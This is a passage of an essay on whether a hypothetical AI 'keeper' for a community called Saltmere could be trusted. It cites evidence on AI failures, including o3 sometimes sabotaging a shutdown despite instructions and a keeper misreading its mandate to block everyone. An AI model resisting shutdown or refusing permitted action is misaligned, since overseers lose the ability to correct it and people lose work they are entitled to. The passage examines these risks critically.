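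These results bear only loosely on a future keeper. The proposals assume that researchers have already solved alignment, so evidence that they haven't yet is no objection to how the proposals would work afterwards. A keeper that misreads its mandate may also stop everyone from acting, while a user can look elsewhere when a chatbot refuses a harmless request. Many of the worst results come from tests designed to provoke failures, and the news doesn't cover agents that follow their instructions for a month. No experiment has run an AI for even ten years to see whether its reading of a rule changes.

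The shutdown test gives some reason to doubt that greater intelligence will keep a mandate small by itself. o3 was one of the most capable models available in the spring of 2025, yet it sometimes sabotaged a shutdown despite clear instructions to allow it. If Saltmere's founders had to choose a keeper with 2026 methods, they would do better to start with the bell in each cell and a door that can only open.
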